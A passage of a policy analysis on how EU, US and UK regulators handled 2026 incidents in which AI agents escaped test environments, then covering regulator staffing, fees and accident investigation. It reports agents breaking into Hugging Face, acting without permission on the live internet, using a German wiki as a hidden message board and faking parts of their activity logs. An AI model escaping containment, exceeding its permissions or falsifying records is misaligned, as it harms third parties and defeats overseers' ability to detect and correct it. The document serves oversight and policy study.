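Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had escaped, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

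OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July, saying that its own security team had discovered the activity. The Reuters timeline suggests instead that Hugging Face's announcement alerted OpenAI. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions on 30 July, and Meta later disclosed incidents of its own.

In the spring, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story on 4 September, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Any estimate of how often such incidents happen therefore depends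 heavily on what companies admit and what journalists find.

### The European Commission's response

The Commission heard about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents before the public did. According to Foo (2026), its officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it privately and would send more information. The Commission could not yet demand anything, because its enforcement powers began two days later.

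It is less clear what OpenAI filed formally. Euractiv reported that the company had made no formal report on one incident this year that the AI Office knew about. Crowdfund Insider's *Scary*, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German website. These accounts may concern different incidents. Officials can still act on an incident they hear about by phone, but a formal report gives the Office a dated record to compare with the company's later statements.

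The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, on security and other subjects. It turned to the incidents themselves in the autumn:

- On 9 October the Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.
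- In November it sent both companies further questions. As Uuk summarises them, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since.
- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc.

The Commission waited about eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure before demanding information about the incidents, and after four months it was still asking how many there had been. It used only its power to request information. It had probably learned much informally in the meantime, and a small office with a new procedure might well take that long. But if a model had still been attacking other companies, eleven weeks would have been far too long.

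The Commission also faces a legal problem that more staff wouldn't solve. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

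There is a decent argument that the exemption does not cover these incidents. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU, the exemption is harder to apply to it than to the unreleased prototype that took part in the same attack.

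The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had intended to keep its models in a closed environment, but they reached real companies, so a court may have to decide whether the exclusion applies. Until then, officials who investigate an escape during testing can't be sure that a fine would survive an appeal.

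Responding to incidents also leaves fewer staff for other work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and that the Commission should not devote its resources solely to cyberattacks and loss of control. Her point about priorities is fair, but with 71 people on enforcement, the AI Office would find it hard to investigate two of the largest developers and examine risks to fundamental rights at the same time.

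### The American response

The FBI heard about the attack first, from the victim. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI later told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. No federal agency had a specific power to make an AI developer explain itself.

Members of Congress therefore wrote letters, including one on 31 July in which the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had failed to notice in real time. Such requests have no legal force, and Mission Local reported that members of Congress had little success in getting key records. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* noted a report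 in August that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. The White House Accord that followed in September was voluntary.

A California law that seemed to be written for such a case didn't apply. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack fell short of what developers must report, according to Mission Local. KQED attributes this partly to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment. They think the requirement to show materially increased catastrophic risk was the bigger obstacle, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

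Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee holding the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office can hardly tell either, because a developer that wrongly decides an event isn't reportable files no report, just like a developer with nothing to report.

State attorneys general were better placed, because they have general powers to investigate companies. California's attorney general announced an investigation. Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others asked the company for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to produce its records, but a state lawyer who receives thousands of pages of agent logs still needs someone who can understand them.

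The incidents changed some minds about the law. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the state's AI law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed trigger was narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would have met that test.

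A broader definition of an incident would bring in more useful warnings, but also more reports to process. Models often cheat on tests in surprising ways, and if developers had to report every case, trivial reports would overwhelm a small state office. Arnold and Llerena want fuller reports than the state laws require, but they would limit the burden by letting companies cover less urgent events in regular reports. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also give an agency the authority to adjust the definition as it learns. That works only if the agency has people who can learn from the reports, which Arnold and Llerena accept would take staff and probably some outside auditors.

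### The British response

Britain had no reporting duty to enforce. In the first days, the only official to respond publicly was Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who said the breach carried "material national security risks", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. The AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had not yet published anything.

On 4 August the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. AISI had run the test 122 times on several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted on the live internet without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

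MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then investigated, published the numbers and changed how it runs tests. This is the best example of a public body responding to an AI incident in 2026. But AISI controlled the test and held all the logs, which would not be the case if a company's models escaped. The hour is counted from discovery, so it leaves out any time the agents were active before that. When a testing institute causes an incident, somebody else also needs to check its account.

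Other officials mostly made statements. The technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that detecting incidents after they happened would not be enough, according to UKTN (2026). On 4 September the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan with questions about the OpenAI incident. He told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if that proved to be the way to guarantee testing before deployment, as ITPro's *Reports* notes. Britain used no legal power over OpenAI or Anthropic because it had none designed for such incidents.

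### Four years to write a reporting rule

In March 2022 the US Congress tried to set up compulsory reporting for ordinary cyberattacks by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance will have to report major attacks to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't report. Unlike the state AI laws, CIRCIA puts the duty on the victim, who has less reason to hide an attack than the company whose software carried it out.

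None of this applies until CISA issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents the law covers. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and had to finish the rule by October 2025. It moved the date to May 2026, missed that too, and was still finalising the rule in November 2026, more than four and a half years after the law passed.

CISA lost many staff in 2025, but that can't explain the whole delay. The draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and companies and members of Congress objected that this was far too many. Many of those organisations already report attacks to other regulators and didn't want to fill in another form. An AI reporting law that covered only a few developers would avoid much of this argument. Lawmakers could avoid more of it by putting the definitions in the law itself, though that would make them harder for an agency to change.

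CISA estimated in its draft that it would receive roughly 25,000 reports a year. If an official spends an hour on each, reading them takes about 16 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. If one report in 20 also needs a week's work, that takes another 31 staff. These workloads are hypothetical, but they illustrate how following up a small share of reports could take more staff than reading all of them. Frontier developers would send far fewer reports, perhaps dozens a year, so almost all the work would be investigation. The EU's national authorities may face a workload closer to CISA's when reports on thousands of high-risk systems start to arrive.

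### What an accident investigator does

AI has no equivalent of the investigators who examine aviation accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency with about 430 staff. It investigates around 1,200 civil aviation accidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft, as well as selected rail, road, shipping and pipeline accidents. It can't write rules or fine anyone. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, and the transportation secretary has to respond within 90 days, though the department may decline to adopt them.

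The NTSB's powers to collect evidence are much stronger. An aircraft operator must notify the agency immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recordings. Investigators can issue subpoenas. They usually publish a preliminary report in about a month, but the full investigation often takes one to two years.

The NTSB doesn't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline as "parties" to the investigation, and they work under its direction. In 2024, after Boeing talked to reporters about the investigation into a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering. A government with few AI engineers could use the same arrangement with developers, as long as it stayed in charge.

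OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation into its own incident. It let in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and they published a serious report in late August. But OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had handled the incident, which an accident investigator would normally ask about first. Perhaps a company would refuse access on any other terms, and a partial report is better than none, but only a public body with legal powers can reject such limits and still get access.

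The NTSB also separates finding the cause from assigning blame. Courts cannot use its conclusions about probable cause as evidence in claims for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to be guarded with it. The AI Office has to do both jobs, so an engineer at OpenAI who explains candidly what went wrong may be helping to build a case for a fine of up to 3% of the company's turnover.

Reports help only if somebody analyses them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that existing records contained more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters coming too close to each other there in a little over three years. The aviation regulator had this data but hadn't acted on it. Within six weeks of the crash the NTSB urgently recommended closing the helicopter route, and the regulator closed it.

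Good funding also matters here. By 2021 the NTSB had more than 400 investigations that were over two years old. It cleared them over the next two years, after hiring more people and changing how it managed cases.

An AI investigator could be much smaller. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, 30 technical staff would cost about $10.5 million a year, which is tiny by industry standards but slightly more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work in 2026. The unit would need its own arrangements with developers before an incident. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them, so the engineers had to use a Chinese model. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access.

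Evidence would be harder to collect after an AI incident than after a plane crash. An aircraft's recorders are built to survive, and the airline can't easily alter them. An AI developer holds nearly all the records of what its model did. The model may also tamper with them, as METR and Redwood found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Investigators would need records that neither the model nor the company could change, and developers would have to start keeping them before the next incident.

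## How fast can capacity be rebuilt?

A government that decided today to set up an AI accident investigator or double its testing team might have the money well before it had people who could do the work. Governments have tried to shorten that wait by hiring under special rules, charging companies fees, borrowing experts and automating some tasks. Some of these remedies work much faster than others, and some are much easier to undo.

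### The American hiring drive

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to recruit AI specialists, an effort the White House called the National AI Talent Surge. In the following month, applications for AI jobs through the government's technology recruitment programmes rose by an average of 288%, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Agencies had hired more than 150 people by late April 2024 and more than 200 by late July, Government Executive (2024) reported. The White House wanted to add 500 by 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024).

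Special hiring rules helped, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) noted that a number of agencies were using direct-hire authority, which lets them appoint a qualified applicant without ranking all the others first. Pay was harder to fix. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says that senior researchers would need more than that, which NIST has special authority to pay.

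Most of the new specialists were gone by April 2025. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter for the drive, said she had helped to hire about 250 people in less than a year and estimated that 10% of them, or about 25, were still in the federal government, according to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. This is one person's estimate, and Quirarte had also resigned, but other former officials said too that most of the hires had left quickly.

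The speed of the drive made its recruits easy to remove, since many were on fixed terms or still on probation. Probation generally lasts one or two years, according to GAO's *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026). Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires along with thousands of other probationary and fixed-term staff. It also closed one of the offices where technologists worked and took over another. Brookings (2025) found that agencies often had to rehire people they had fired, but that doesn't show how many AI specialists came back.

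The Trump administration then began its own hiring drive, the Tech Force, in December 2025. By November 2026 it had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). They work across various agencies, and OPM's director has hinted at tracks for particular departments (Robles, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, 2026). Such tracks could be one way to send some of the engineers to a testing centre like CAISI.

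Both drives show that the US government can recruit a few hundred technologists within a year. But many of the Biden recruits worked on services such as tax filing and veterans' care, so only some would have known how to test a model or question a developer. Tech Force posts also last only two years. A House bill would give participants a quicker route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

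### Charging the companies

Fees can free a regulator from some of the uncertainty of annual budgets. The FDA has the longest record of this, having charged drug companies since 1992. Before then, it had backlogs of overdue applications because it lacked staff, according to an official in its drug centre whose remarks RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported. Reviews at the time took 29 months on average, according to Yale researchers cited by RAPS. The FDA now aims to review new kinds of drug within 12 months of receiving an application, or eight months for priority drugs.

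Comparing an average with a target makes the new system look somewhat better than it was. Congress also introduced the money and the deadlines together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the money clearly paid for more staff. Fees covered 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024. According to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, the amount the FDA could collect from prescription drug makers grew from about $459 million in 2008 to about $1.4 billion in 2024, while its staff for human drugs grew from 2,996 to 7,542.

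The FDA's tobacco programme is a closer parallel for a new AI regulator, because it started from nothing in 2009 with fees covering its whole cost. It had the equivalent of 90 full-time staff in 2010, 236 in 2011 and 379 in 2012, and did not pass 1,000 until 2020. Even so, in October 2022 more than 50,000 tobacco products were on sale awaiting an FDA decision. The health department's inspector general, who was examining e-cigarettes, blamed the delays on trouble hiring and keeping staff. The law doesn't allow the FDA to charge e-cigarette makers fees. An AI law could make the same mistake if it charged only a few frontier developers but gave the regulator thousands of smaller companies to supervise.

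Critics say drug fees make the FDA dependent on the industry it regulates. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies every five years, and many of the goals are about speed. If the deadline studies by Carpenter and his colleagues are right, such goals could lead to worse decisions. The law also limits what the FDA can spend the fees on. Drug fees can pay for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, but medical device fees can pay for only a narrower set of checks after approval.

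The fee system also has safeguards. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if Congress sets the amount and keeps the agency's public funding above a level based on 1997, so legislators can't simply replace public money with company money. The Yale researchers want to reform the system rather than abolish it.

Fees did not protect the FDA's staff from political decisions. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 posts, 18% of the 2024 total. Drug companies later asked why payroll spending from their fees had risen in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). In July 2026 Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FDA, asked GAO to find out which funds had paid for the layoffs.

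The sums would be small for frontier AI. If the six companies in the White House Accord split IFP's $84 million budget for CAISI equally, each would pay $14 million a year. But a regulator with only six payers could be far more vulnerable to one angry company than the FDA is. A levy that legislators set in law, as for BaFin's supervision of banks, would be safer than an amount the regulator had to negotiate with each developer.

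### Borrowing people and tests

Borrowed experts can start much sooner than permanent staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Private companies are not eligible, which reduces conflicts of interest but rules out direct loans from AI developers, where much of the expertise is. IFP suggests that CAISI use these loans, borrow staff from other agencies for free, and take payment from agencies that want it to test something. IFP considers all of these stopgaps, too small to sustain even a limited CAISI.

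American states can bring in AI experts through fellowships. Siegel Singh describes a revamped California programme that will place more of them in state agencies or the legislature, and suggests paying for such posts from endowments or other private funds. There seem to be enough people who want this kind of work, since the Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. But fellows usually leave after a year or two and take much of what they learned with them. Their funders may also have a stake in the policies they work on.

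European authorities also borrow outside expertise. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and gets technical help from the nonprofit METR, which also works with Britain's AISI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR can't promise to cover every notable release. AI companies have also given METR access to their models and free use of them. An authority that relies on METR may therefore have to wait while METR does other work, and it still partly depends on the goodwill of the companies it supervises.

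Governments can also share testing. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before release. Joint tests save most on designing tasks, which is expensive early work. They save less on enforcement, because an authority that wants to fine a developer has to prove its case under its own law and might struggle to use results that another government keeps secret.

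### What AI can do for a small staff

Regulators could use AI to get more done with their existing staff, but few were exploring or piloting it when the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, assessed them in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the report's evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it probably understates how much regulators use AI now.

In Israel, more than 23,000 nonprofits a year need a certificate that they are properly managed. In 2024 the responsible unit introduced a system that reads their documents and flags signs of mismanagement or corruption. By the government's own account, the average response time fell from 45 days to one hour. Supervisors now concentrate on the flagged cases. Denmark's product safety authority uses a tool that searches the web for dangerous products in 16 European countries. Market surveillance authorities could probably use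 something similar to find AI systems on sale without the documents the AI Act requires.

These tasks have fairly clear right answers and many past examples, whereas audits of frontier models have few of either. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag test runs in which a model may have cheated, then has several people check them. This helps with the long logs that slow down audits. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So AI can already speed up much of the reading, but officials still need people to invent tests that a developer hasn't seen.

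Regulators also need skilled staff to notice when a tool is wrong, and the OECD warns that a lack of expertise can lead to misuse. An AI authority has the further problem that the best tools come from companies it supervises. Checking the same file with models from two or three rival developers would reduce the risk, though the models might make the same mistakes.

Some work needs a person no matter what the tools can do. An official has to decide how much risk is acceptable, listen to the company's objections, sign the order and explain it to a court or parliament. German law, for example, allows a fully automated administrative decision only where another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion, and banning a high-risk system would nearly always involve discretion. An advisory group on the European Commission's civil service said in October 2026 that officials must take responsibility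 for AI outputs that go out under their names, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026).

Israel's system is a poor guide to which AI decisions to automate. If it wrongly clears a charity, some public money may be misspent, but officials can review the charity again the next year. A regulator that wrongly clears a frontier model may not be able to correct the mistake, so a person should review approvals as well as refusals.

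### Budget years and doubling times

AI progress makes slow hiring a bigger problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Public models reach up to 27 hours on the newest tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

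If the time a government needs to get working staff is *m* months, and the trend holds, task length will have grown by this factor when they are ready:

Growth = 2^(*m* / 3.6)

Tasks would be about 10 times as long after 12 months and about 100 times as long after 24 months. At the older rate, they would be about 11 times as long after 24 months.

| Jurisdiction | Starting point | Where the staff are | Likely time to working staff |
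|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | Budget request for 2027, in early 2026 | No full-year budget by early December 2026; hiring, clearance and training still to come | About two years |
| European Union (AI Office) | Call in July 2026 for about 40 contract posts | Posts due during 2027, if the budget allows | One to two years |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | £100 million in 2023 | More than 30 technical staff in 2024 | About one year |
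| Germany (Bundesnetzagentur) | Estimate of 43 posts, February 2026 | No further posts planned for 2027 | Two to three years |

The last column contains estimates, except for Britain, where AISI published its first model tests in May 2024. AISI was quick partly because it hired people who already knew how to test models. Training new inspectors takes longer. FDA officials told GAO that fully training an investigator of clinical research can take two to three years, so a Tech Force member might leave just as they became fully trained.

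Critics doubt that the METR trend describes real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on the trend with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 and 41 times the companies' own figures. The doubling time looks more reliable. It changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the way METR estimates human completion times. Naam's objection also matters less for security than for office work, because a hacker who can try an attack many times doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

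Even if the trend holds, a regulator doesn't need ten times the staff each year, because the number of models to test grows far more slowly and better AI tools help officials too. The bigger problem is that tests go out of date. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few hard tasks. Harder tasks are also expensive to build. The set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

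IFP's budget for CAISI assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That may be true of tests for whether a model will help someone make a known toxin. But METR's experience suggests that a testing centre will need to keep building tests of long, independent work, and that $84 million may pay for less than IFP expects.

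### Should a weak regulator use its powers early?

The organisations behind November's open letter want the Commission to use all its powers over AI developers. One argument for this is that officials learn the work by doing it. By handling real cases, they find out which questions companies evade and which documents they should have requested. A contested case can also settle what the law allows. Only a court can say for certain whether the AI Act covers models that escape during internal tests, and it can't do that until the Commission brings a case. Visible work can also attract money. England's Building Safety Regulator got more staff after developers complained publicly about its delays.

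The counterargument is that an early defeat can discredit a regulator for years. Companies would contest its next decisions, good applicants would go elsewhere, and its opponents in parliament would have a reason to cut its budget. Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence over companies rested heavily on its reputation. After fining Clearview AI, Britain's ICO spent more than three years defending its power to issue the fine. It eventually won on that point, so the case partly supports both sides.

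The two sides are partly talking about different powers. If an information request is badly drafted, the AI Office can send another one, but a poorly justified ban on a popular model could do lasting damage. That supports the Office's choice to start with simple requests. But officials who practise only on easy cases won't learn how to prove that a risk assessment was inadequate. The Office would do well to pick one difficult case early and assign its best engineers and lawyers to it. Licensing is a poor way to learn, because applicants have to wait while officials work out how to do the job.

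Officials may still be cautious to protect their careers. The Commission's advisers found a culture that penalises failed experiments more than inaction. In such an office, extra staff might do more preparatory work without making many more decisions.

### What could help within a year

The fastest remedies use money and people a government already has. Agencies can borrow staff, hire outside testers and fill vacant, funded posts through direct hiring within months. The Commerce Department could also support CAISI from a fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year. AI tools for reading documents could help just as quickly where procurement rules allow. The rules in Brussels may not, since the advisers propose only that two or three departments test faster ones by the end of 2027.

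Fees take longer because they need a law. Even renewing them is slow, as with the American drug fees, which expire in September 2027 and have been under negotiation since late 2025. Fees could pay for long-term staff in AI oversight, but an office that starts in 2027 and grows as fast as the FDA's tobacco programme did would have fewer than 400 people three years later. That would be plenty to oversee a few frontier developers, but far too few to oversee every system classified as high-risk under the AI Act.

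A government that moved quickly could know much more about frontier models within a year, mainly by paying for tests and for people who can already run them. Inspecting companies, running investigations and defending orders in court take several years to learn, and permanent posts matter more for that work. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, expects many people to hesitate to take government jobs after the dismissals of 2025. The next sign of whether the US can keep its technologists will come in 2028, when the first Tech Force terms end.
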